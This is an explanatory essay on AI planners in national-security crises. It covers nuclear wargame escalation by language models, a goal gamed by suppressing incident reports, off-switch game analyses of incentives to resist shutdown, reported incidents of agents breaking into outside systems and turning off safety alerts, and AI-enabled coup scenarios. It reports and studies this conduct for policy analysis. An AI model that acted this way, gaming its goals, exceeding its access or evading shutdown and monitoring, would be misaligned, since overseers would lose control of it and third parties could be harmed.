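The reduced escalation doesn't justify Elbaum and Panter's conclusion that calls to restrict these models are premature. They tested one model in one scenario, and the countries still escalated over the 14 days, though less. They also acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so the calmer version may have conceded more. A low temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more consistently, which doesn't prevent escalation if that answer is to attack.

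The more serious difficulty is that if fewer than 50 words can calm a model, a few careless or aggressive words may do the opposite. Touchent (2026) found an extreme example in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. He asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. In one version, the country was already winning, so a nuclear strike was unnecessary.

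Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched anyway in 40 per cent of runs when Touchent wrote to it in English, and in none when he wrote in Japanese. He then added a line telling the model which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English, which a user might think harmless, more than doubled the launch rate from 40 per cent.

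Reasoning in Japanese contained more moral language, such as references to millions of lives, although the prompt hadn't mentioned civilians. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing may associate nuclear weapons with their victims, but he couldn't inspect the training data. Switching languages would not stop every model from launching, since GPT-5.2 and four others launched in most runs in every language.

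### Would a model behave this way in a real crisis?

The same model can look peaceful or reckless depending on the test. GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the main 2026 studies.

| Test | GPT-5.2's nuclear choices |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Crossed the threshold of tactical use in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Crossed it in 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Threatened or used nuclear weapons in between 8% and 23% of answers |
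| Touchent | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

Touchent's test is the most permissive, because he told the model that its leaders expected to win and that launching carried no risk. These percentages show that the setting can change the result enormously, so none of them alone can be treated as a model's "nuclear rate". This is a problem for a government that can't foresee the setting of its next crisis.

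Models may also treat the tests as fiction. In Touchent's study, several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but answered when he presented the same choice as a move in an academic game. A model might therefore be more cautious, or unhelpful, if it identified an emergency as real. But military planners often work with hypothetical cases, as in the automated wargames planned for Thunderforge, so a model's behaviour in a game could directly affect a real plan.

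There is little evidence about how people would behave in the same simulations. Of these studies, only Lamparth's compared models with experts. No leader has used nuclear weapons since 1945, but Payne points out that the world has had few great-power crises and may have been lucky. People playing a game for points might also be more reckless than presidents. To find out whether models are more dangerous than human advisers, researchers would have to give both the same scenarios, rules and deadlines.

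The cause of the escalation is also unknown. Payne suggests that models may have learned from Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, or may lack the fear that restrained leaders in 1962. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar whom Jacobs quotes, thinks they may not understand stakes as people do. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a wargame between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and say the cause isn't known. The cause matters for prevention because better scoring would fix a problem created by the game, but wouldn't remove a tendency the model had learned in training.

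Companies have already replaced the models in these studies. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Payne's tournament or the benchmark on the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether the new models are equally warlike or have improved. The similar results from two earlier generations are a reason for caution. Fujimoto and Benz add that arms inspectors can measure a warhead's radiation, but nobody has a comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. A ministry would have to test its own planner repeatedly with the documents and instructions it would use in a crisis, and again after every update.

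Some critics think all this research is aimed at the wrong danger. A guest writer for AI Frontiers argued in June 2026 that politics will always decide whether a country uses nuclear weapons. The writer says political leaders trust their own judgement too much to surrender the most important decision of their lives, or to blindly follow a machine's advice against their own views, and that authoritarian leaders are even less likely to share power. The writer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

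This is a persuasive reason to doubt that a model will launch missiles on its own authority. It is less convincing about advice, since a model can shape a leader's judgement through the reports and options that staff prepare. Zhao expects military planners to have stronger incentives to rely on AI when time is very short, but wargames between machines can't show how far officials would defer to it. The political argument is also weaker outside nuclear war, since a cabinet that would never delegate a missile launch might let software draft the order to call up reservists.

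## Can "keep the country stable" be made a safe goal?

Payne's wargames gave points for territory, and that scoring probably made the models more aggressive. A government that wanted an AI planner to look after the country would have to write its own score. "Keep the country stable" is a bad instruction for software that optimizes whatever it can measure, even though it sounds harmless. Governments can probably write safe enough goals for parts of the work, such as restarting a power grid, but nobody has yet shown how to write one for all of it.

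### What should stay stable?

The instruction doesn't specify what should stay stable, for whom, for how long, or how much freedom people should give up for it. In the three-day blackout in the invented country, the plan depends on the answer to each of these questions.

The grid, the streets and the border can't always be kept stable at the same time. Engineers would reconnect districts slowly to keep the grid steady, while police would reconnect the city centres tonight to keep the streets quiet, at the risk of a second grid collapse. Sending reservists to the border might reassure the public but alarm the neighbouring country.

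The same measure can also help some people and harm others. A night curfew protects shopkeepers but may keep nurses from reaching the hospital. A suburb where elderly people are freezing at home produces no incidents, so a planner that judged calm by counting incidents might send diesel elsewhere.

The planner's choices also depend on the period its goal covers. Mass arrests could empty the streets for a week but leave residents angry for ten years. A planner with a three-day goal has no reason to consider that anger. A ten-year goal would include it, but would also make the planner responsible for events long after the emergency, including who is in government and whether the planner is still running.

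Liberty is the hardest of these to put into a goal. A country under permanent curfew would be very stable by most measures. Unless the goal counts restrictions as a harm, a planner would choose any restriction that prevented even one broken window. Somebody would therefore have to specify in advance how many looted shops justify confining a million people for a night. Cabinets normally debate each case as it arises, and parliaments and courts can disagree with them afterwards. A number in a settings file would replace much of that debate, and few people would know the number existed.

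### Fewer reports and more unrest

Suppose the ministers avoid all this by telling the planner to minimize unrest, which the software tracks by counting the incidents that police and the public report. Without new measures, there would be 100 incidents. The planner compares two plans.

| | True incidents | Reported incidents | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: more patrols and faster deliveries of food and fuel | 60 | 60 | 100% |
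| Plan B: shut down the mobile phone network | 120 | 30 | 25% |

A planner that minimizes reports picks Plan B, because it leads to 30 reports and Plan A leads to 60. But Plan B leaves twice as many true incidents as Plan A and 20 more than doing nothing. The planner needs no hidden purpose to choose it, since it has done exactly what the ministers asked. The ministers would see the number of reports fall and might well believe the plan had worked until phone service returned.

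Forbidding the planner to shut down phones would not be enough, because it could get a similar result by repairing phone masts last in the districts that complain most, or by reassigning the officers who record incidents. The ministers would have to anticipate every such workaround.

Another fix is to adjust the count for people who can't call. If a quarter of incidents get reported, 30 reports mean 120 incidents, and Plan A comes out well ahead. But if the software assumes that half get reported, Plan B appears to cause only 60 incidents and ties with Plan A. If it assumes any higher share, Plan B comes out ahead again. In a blackout, nobody would know the true share. The phone masts are also running out of battery by the second day, so reports would fall even if no one interfered with the network, and a planner might respond to the drop by withdrawing patrols.

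Measures such as hospital admissions, insurance claims and surveys of damaged buildings are better and harder to distort, but they take days or weeks to arrive. They would suit a later inquiry into the planner's performance much better than an urgent decision.

### The off-switch game

A minister who understood Plan B could reject it or switch the planner off. But software that pursues a goal may have an incentive to prevent this, even if nobody has given it a survival instinct. If it forecasts less unrest while it is running than after a shutdown, avoiding the shutdown is a way to reduce unrest. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sums this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The problem is worse when the goal is stability, because elections, official inquiries and changes of software supplier are all disruptions, and a planner could treat each of them as a threat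 to stability.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as a game between a robot and a human, here a planner and a minister. The planner moves first. It can act without asking the minister, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the minister either allows the action or switches the planner off. The planner is supposed to do what is best by the minister's values, but it is uncertain what those values are.

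Take a night curfew in four cities, with invented numbers. The curfew is worth +10 to the minister if she puts public order first and −20 if she puts freedom of movement first. The planner gives the first possibility a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. Its choices then have these average values:

- Imposing the curfew at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Deferring to a minister who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she approves the curfew only when it is good.
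- Deferring to a minister who gives the wrong answer with probability *e* is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*. She sometimes blocks a good curfew and sometimes approves a bad one.

Deferring is the best choice as long as the minister errs less than 43 per cent of the time. Asking her is useful because her answer gives the planner information it lacks, but it becomes less useful as the planner grows more certain. The next table keeps the same payoffs and changes only the planner's confidence that the curfew is good.

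| Planner's confidence | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a perfect minister | Asking is best if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

A planner certain of the +10 gains nothing by deferring to the minister, and loses on average if she can make mistakes. With a minister whose judgement is useless, a planner that was 60 per cent confident would do nothing, which is fairly safe, but one that was 90 per cent confident would go ahead without her.

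Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that a robot never loses by deferring to a human who always chooses in line with her own values, and that it strictly gains if its action might be either good or bad for her. Their example of a human who doesn't choose this reliably is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car can judge what to do better than the toddler can, so nobody would want the toddler to have an off switch. A sufficiently confident AI planner could treat an exhausted minister the same way, as someone who shouldn't be able to switch it off. How often real officials err when they check an AI's work is a separate question.

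### What the game assumes

The most important assumption is that the planner's goal is whatever the minister values. This is false for a planner whose goal is a low count of reports. Such a planner learns nothing about the count from her veto, so it treats the veto as a random event that might shut it down, like a power failure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot has no positive incentive to defer to a human whose choice it treats as random.

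The planner must also have a sensible degree of uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, cites work by Carey showing that an AI with wrong beliefs about people's values or rationality can still resist correction, even if its designers built it to be uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that with a fallible human, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone, but the 43 per cent limit in the example shows that it isn't sufficient. Designers can't solve this by making the planner as unsure as possible, because it would then be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of options the robot has, and a planner for national emergencies would have thousands.

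The game has no penalty for asking the minister, but in a blackout asking takes time. At 90 per cent confidence, asking a perfect minister scores only two points more than acting, so if the delay loses more than two points, the planner does better by bypassing her. The game also has only one decision, and her answer is the planner's only new source of information. If the planner could learn more elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed, and then decide.

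The final assumption is that the minister knows everything relevant that the planner knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. In its example, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, but not which system the deletion code suits. The assistant knows which system the code suits, but not which one her computer runs.

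Old code on the old system earns 3 points, and new code on the new system earns 5. New code crashes the old system and loses 5 points, while old code on the new system fails and loses 1. If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to approve only on the new system, which averages 1 point. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant therefore does best by bypassing her half the time, even though she has made no mistake and they share the same goal.

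If the human could see everything the assistant sees, it could always defer to her at no loss. But Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the human only some of the missing information, or giving the AI less information, made the AI defer less. So if a cabinet reads a one-page summary of thousands of sensor readings, a somewhat longer summary would not necessarily make the planner more willing to wait.

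*The Veto Variable* describes a different approach from Elliott Thornley, which is to design an AI with no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time. Such an AI would have no reason to resist a shutdown, even if it were certain of its goal. That would remove one danger of a stability goal, but it would not stop the planner from choosing Plan B while it was running.

The game describes an incentive, but language models do not simply calculate expected value. Whether they respect limits in practice has to be tested by observation, and a good deal of evidence on this emerged in 2026.

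### Do current AI systems stay within their authority?

They usually do, but the exceptions have been serious. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to do better on the test. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. This is the same failure as Plan B, because the test score stood in for skill and the agents pursued the score in a way no examiner wanted.

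Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reported similar behaviour in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, where Anthropic and OpenAI models acted against real people and organizations. The institute recorded 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

Anthropic separately disclosed four incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. In one, a model reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target and deleted some of the business's records. Anthropic found the first three by searching 141,000 transcripts, or about one incident per 47,000. This low rate is weak reassurance, because most of those models may never have had an opportunity to reach the outside world. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* explains that the company used an AI agent for the search and that the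 search missed the fourth incident.

Some later cases had little to do with hacking exercises. In September, OpenAI disclosed that a model researching public statistics had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service, though the company found no evidence that it had reached personal information. In October, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026), OpenAI reported that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened or turned off alerts meant to reveal misbehaviour, and said it had no satisfying explanation yet. In November, it described an agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never ran them.

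The developers' assessments are milder than the headlines. When OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behaviour in September, it warned that they were individual cases and didn't show how common such behaviour was, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). It told ITPro that it had found nothing else as severe or large as the Hugging Face incident, and that some of the other activity was comparable to spam. But developers don't claim to have solved the underlying problem. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the company does not yet have a plan to align a superintelligent AI.

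Nobody knows how often AI agents act against their users' intent. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had 44 clear cases in its database by May 2026, according to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*. The UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the month to 7 August. At that rate, its count would pass METR's total in four days, so the two groups evidently count different things. A rise in reports may also reflect more agents in use and more people looking for incidents.

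The tests were unusual, since in several of them models were told to attack something and the barriers were faulty. A ministry would presumably not ask its planner to hack anyone. But according to ITPro, both companies partly blamed tasks that were too hard or impossible. Emergencies produce many such tasks. "End the unrest by morning", for example, may be impossible to do lawfully. A planner with that instruction, access to the phone network and no honest way to succeed would be in much the same position as the agents in July.

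People can also grant too much authority by accident. Mint describes a man whose Meta Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and gave the buyer his address. He had chosen the "Always" permission setting and thought the agent would still ask him about offers. Meta said Muse had not breached its privacy controls and promised a clearer prompt. Officials writing an emergency decree at night could similarly give an AI planner more authority over the police than they intended.

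### When the government is the source of instability

A planner that obeys its instructions perfectly could still be dangerous if the people in office use "stability" to mean staying in power. An opposition rally, a general strike and a critical newspaper all make a government less secure. Before a close election, an official could truthfully describe them to the planner as threats to the government and instruct it to prevent them.

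In *AI in Government*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) describe how the purposes of an AI's owners shape its work. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body under President Trump, planned to use an AI tool to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Schneier and Sanders accept that a government could tidy up its laws neutrally, as Ireland has done with human staff. But the American sponsors openly wanted deregulation, and the software would serve that aim. They still think AI could do much good in government if independent inspectors could enforce rules on its use, though the administration had already fired several such inspectors when Schneier and Sanders wrote.

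An AI planner could also make it easier to seize power. A coup normally needs many people, including officers to give orders, soldiers to carry them out, and technicians to take over the broadcasts. Any of them can refuse or warn someone. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their own systems, argues that a small group with highly advanced AI could do without most of these people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies could make this possible.

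Tom Davidson, who co-wrote a report on AI-enabled coups, distinguishes a military coup from an "executive coup" by a sitting head of state in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The second is more relevant to a crisis planner. During the blackout, a planner able to set police rosters, cut phones and call up reservists would let a president do with one login what would otherwise take the cooperation of thousands of people. He could carry out the coup by declaring that the emergency was continuing, without having to storm any buildings.

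*AI Behind Closed Doors* adds that power could shift without anyone plotting to take it, if a government came to depend on a company's AI for critical operations. The company would then have influence over national policy that voters had not given it.

Critics have attacked parts of this argument. *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of Davidson's report, includes the objection that a takeover by people may be less bad than a takeover by AI. The reply is that a human takeover could lead to an AI takeover, because plotters would have to trust the AI with enormous power and would have few people left to control it. *The coup that arrived early*, a post on the LessWrong forum, complains that the report offers no clear way to tell a responsible limited release of a powerful model from an unhealthy concentration of access. The same difficulty would arise with any government planner, because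 the state would have both good and bad reasons to keep it secret from most people.

*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos* claims only that newer models reduce the number of people needed for targeted disruption. Disrupting a country is much easier than governing it, since a new ruler needs clerks, soldiers and taxpayers to cooperate. The risk would be greatest where AI had already replaced many of these people.

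### Losing influence slowly

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control over their states without a coup or a disobedient AI. States serve their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders. If AI did most of this work, rulers would depend less on the public and have less reason to listen to it. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its taxpayers.

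AI systems would appeal especially to states that put stability and control above other values, because software doesn't take bribes, build a rival power base or object on moral grounds. A state that could predict unrest and stop it early might be very safe, but people would lose protest as a last resort against bad government. In a blackout, for example, some crowds may be looting, while others are angry that their district always gets power last. A planner that dispersed both would stop the looting but also suppress the complaint about how power is distributed.

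Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kulveit and colleagues' scenario leaves out politics. He says it includes developments that reinforce one another but none that counteract them, so society slides into catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects conflict, organized resistance and sudden changes of direction, as with earlier technologies.

He is probably right that the process is not inevitable. It is also unclear why ministers would lose power to an AI that did what they asked. They might gain power at the citizens' expense, which would make the danger more like an executive coup. But Jedlička's pushback depends on people being able to organize, and governments restrict meetings and communications during emergencies. A planner introduced as a temporary measure during a blackout may meet less resistance than one that a parliament debates in an ordinary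 year.

### Narrower ways to use a planner

Giving the planner a narrow task removes much of the difficulty with the goal. If the task is to reconnect forty specific substations without overloading a line, engineers can measure the result within minutes, and nobody has to define national stability. The drawback is that people would have to settle conflicts between several narrow planners, such as which one gets the diesel.

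A narrow task isn't enough to make a planner safe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were only trying to pass a test. The planner's access has to be as narrow as its task, so a planner that runs the power grid should have no connection to the phone network. Such limits will sometimes block a useful action, such as texting residents before their power returns. Hindustan Times reports that several American banks are restricting what their agents can reach and reviewing how to stop them. India's central bank has proposed that the firms it regulates be able to override or deactivate their models.

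Time limits address the planner's incentive to keep its role. Its authority could expire after 24 hours unless ministers renewed it, and nothing after that point would count towards its score, so it would gain nothing from staying in charge longer. But it would then also ignore any later harm, and might use up the hospitals' reserve fuel to keep the final hour quiet. In Payne's wargames, deadlines appeared to make one model far more willing to use nuclear weapons. Politicians can also renew a temporary power every day for years.

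If the planner can only advise, a minister has to approve Plan B before anyone shuts down the phones. This preserves her legal authority and gives her a chance to notice the mistake, but it adds delay. It also doesn't correct the ranking, so she will still see Plan B at the top with a forecast of 30 incidents. An honest display would show that 30 is the number of reported incidents and that the plan prevents people from reporting them. Kulveit and colleagues think advice could become a form of control over time, as politicians ask AI what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

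A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of offshore oil platforms in Britain have to produce one. For a grid planner, the claims might be that the software can send commands only to the listed substations, that its worst possible error would cut mains power to hospitals for less time than their generators can run, and that staff can take over within five minutes. Each claim would need its own tests, and an outsider could challenge each one separately.

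Such a safety case has to cover more than the AI model. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, calls for "system-level assurance" that includes everything around the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes several layers of safeguards: isolated environments during research, close monitoring of internal use, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release. These safeguards could provide evidence for a safety case, but a government would still have to show that they were adequate for its own use.

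Testing can support only some of the claims in a safety case. If 3,000 test runs produce no forbidden action, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000, but only if the runs resemble the emergency in which the planner will work. That is plausible for a power grid, but not for a frightened city or a neighbouring country's cabinet. A safety case for "keep the country stable" would fail before testing began, because the people writing it couldn't agree on what it claimed.

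Safety cases are also slow and expensive to prepare, and the people who know enough to write one usually work for the agency or company that wants approval. An independent reviewer with the power to refuse approval would help. A rule that the case lapses whenever the supplier changes the model would also help, although the ministry might then have to use an older version in an emergency.

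## Can the people in charge really check the planner?

Nearly every proposal for an AI planner relies on a person to catch its mistakes. Officers on both sides of the Cold War caught computer errors, but they had evidence from other sources or good reasons to distrust the computer. Officials working with an AI planner in a crisis may have neither. Experiments suggest that most people resist most bad advice from a machine, though not reliably enough for decisions about war.

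### What a real check needs

Suppose the planner in the three-day blackout proposes calling up the reservists and a minister has to approve it. Her approval is a real check only if she would probably have refused a bad proposal. To recognise and refuse one, she needs time, independent information, competence and the freedom to say no.

The person checking the planner needs enough time to examine the reasons for an order as well as the order itself. An American president who wanted to launch on warning might have seven minutes to do this.

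Independent information is information the planner didn't supply. Military Times reports that Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk in 2004, saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A system's report of "machine-gun fire from a vehicle" would have been accurate, but an officer with only that report would have had little reason to hesitate.

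People can lose their skills while the software improves. Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, has called targeting a dying career field, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to do the work. If Maven lets a small staff replace a large one, the army will train far fewer officers who could spot a bad target without it.

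A minister is free to refuse the planner's plan only if there is an alternative and the minister can say no without first proving the planner wrong.

A government is most tempted to use an AI planner when time is short, reports are piling up and there aren't enough experienced staff. The same conditions make the planner hard to check.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, a training tape got into the American computer that combined warning data from satellites and radars, and screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Within about six minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found that none was detecting any missiles.

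On 3 June 1980, screens at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces showed two missiles coming from submarines and, seconds later, many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the changing numbers made no sense, and screens at the warning centre that supplied the data showed no sign of an attack. Engineers eventually traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip.

Petrov had less evidence in September 1983. Soviet satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches, and ground radars couldn't yet have seen real missiles over the horizon. Relations were also very tense, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier. He relied on what he knew about the new system and about how a real attack would probably look, and reported a false alarm without being sure it was one. Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won't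 solve AI warfare's risks* that people who ask for a human in the loop presumably have someone like Petrov in mind.

The Americans could therefore consult separate sensors, while Petrov had to rely on expertise. The 1980 fault was also easy to notice because a chip filled a screen with impossible numbers. An AI planner's mistakes might be less obvious, since a fluent two-page assessment with a map is much harder to doubt. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that AI errors are now often plausible but false statements.

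These cases can't show how often people would catch a false alarm, because if someone had believed one and launched, there might have been no one left to record it.

People can also make mistakes by distrusting a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. In 2003, automated Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame both machine error and an organization that relied on the automatic settings by default. Teaching a minister to be suspicious of everything the planner produces would not solve this, because she needs to know when to trust it.

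### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very good warning system produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and the system catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years.

Over ten million days there would be ten attacks, and the system would catch nearly all of them, but it would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. About ten of its 1,010 alarms would be real, or about 1 per cent. An official who has heard that the system "catches 99 per cent of attacks" could easily assume that an alarm is 99 per cent likely to be real.

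The result depends heavily on the situation and on whether there is a second system. In the table, both systems have the same error rates and both have to raise an alarm.

| Situation | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Ordinary day, one system | 1% |
| Ordinary day, two fully independent systems agree | 99% |
| Ordinary day, two systems agree but share a tenth of their false alarms | 9% |
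| War scare with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack that day, one system | 91% |

A second system is very valuable if it fails for different reasons. Even if both systems had to agree, the pair would still catch 98 per cent of attacks. But most of the benefit disappears if even one false alarm in ten affects both systems. Two AI models that use the same faulty satellite feed could easily share more errors than that.

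In a war scare, the same alarm is much more likely to be real, so an officer who always dismissed alarms because of the 1 per cent figure would be making a serious mistake. But it is hard to know how likely an attack was before the alarm. In the blackout, the ministers' main estimate, 70 per cent, came from the planner. If they use that estimate to decide whether to believe the planner's alarm, they may be counting the same evidence twice.

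### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest test of automation bias in a military setting. In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they saw ten aircraft for seven or ten seconds each, with some features partly or completely hidden.

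Participants first gave their own answer. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Their response to AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience switched in about 20 per cent of cases, those with a moderate background in 25 per cent, and those with the most in 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

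The curve is plausible, but the differences are modest and the survey included few experts. Only 25 people answered both of the researchers' factual questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer also isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. Participants got 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given them 50 per cent, so many of them had good reason to listen to anyone who claimed to know better.

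Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and the public in 9 per cent. These percentages understate how readily people followed wrong advice, because the totals appear to include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent, and even the lower rate is high for a decision that could start a war.

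Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is probably too high, so it may not show that distrust of AI is a bigger problem than excessive trust. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched answers, and judging by the number of trials, they seem to have included people whose first answer was already right. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

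The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it hadn't, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Taking testing into account is sensible, but it depends on suppliers describing their tests honestly. A supplier that had tried its planner only on floods could call it "extensively tested" and win a cabinet's trust in a border crisis.

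Both experiments may understate the danger from an AI planner. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a minister would usually see the planner's recommendation before forming a view. The researchers also tested only whether people accepted bad advice, not whether they noticed when a warning was missing. During the blackout, a planner might leave a freezing suburb off its list of emergencies, and officials would have no recommendation about that suburb to question or reject.

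A better planner could make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people made significantly more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This fits with Paul Scharre's worry that users would stop checking a system that had performed well in peacetime.

Even experts may fail to check an AI planner properly. Christopher Whyte, a researcher on cyber conflict, reported two experiments in *Learning to Trust Skynet* (2023) on how national-security decision-makers might respond to AI. Technical expertise helped respondents judge how credible and useful an input was. But this advantage weakened when they believed a human was involved alongside the AI, and they became more willing to act on less information. If this holds in real crises, telling officials that a human is in the loop could make them check less.

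### The Taiwan exercise

The experiments tested individuals, but ministers decide in groups. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe an exercise at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They gave experts on technology and on the region a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan, along with an imaginary AI assistant that could suggest military actions and explain the likely consequences.

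The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended what it did, and they wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow a decision down, even though speed is one of the main arguments for using it. A cabinet that checked a planner properly would lose some of the time the planner had saved.

Experts also worry that officials could defer too readily to an AI. One compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. A junior analyst might not dare to challenge an adviser with that reputation, and the group could settle on the AI's view even though everyone was free to object. But an AI could also counter groupthink if officials used it to argue against their preferred plan.

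The exercise also raised the question of who would own the AI adviser. The agency with the most money would probably build the best system, and in Washington that is likely to be the Defense Department. An AI built on its assumptions might favour military options, and diplomats would then have to argue against the AI's advice as well as the generals'.

This discussion among specialists is weaker evidence than an experiment. Chivvis and Kavanagh don't say how many people took part, they had no comparison group without an AI, and they didn't measure the quality of any decision. People who study AI for a living are also more likely than tired cabinet members to ask how it works.

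### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The error began with intelligence about the ship's cargo list from the Pacific branch of US Special Operations Command. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*, which summarises the CNN investigation, explains that an analyst at the command asked a chatbot about this intelligence. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard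 intelligence report, which went out across the military.

Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the intelligence more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation. CNN's sources didn't name these officials, and Keating notes that it is unclear how they found the mistake. They may have read the original cargo list, consulted another agency or asked the analyst, and each possibility would suggest a different way to prevent the next error.

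The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that four people familiar with the episode spoke to CNN, while the Pentagon and the Pacific command didn't respond. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. One source said the report "almost started a war". The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* changed this to World War III, which goes well beyond the source's words. China might have responded to a boarding with a protest.

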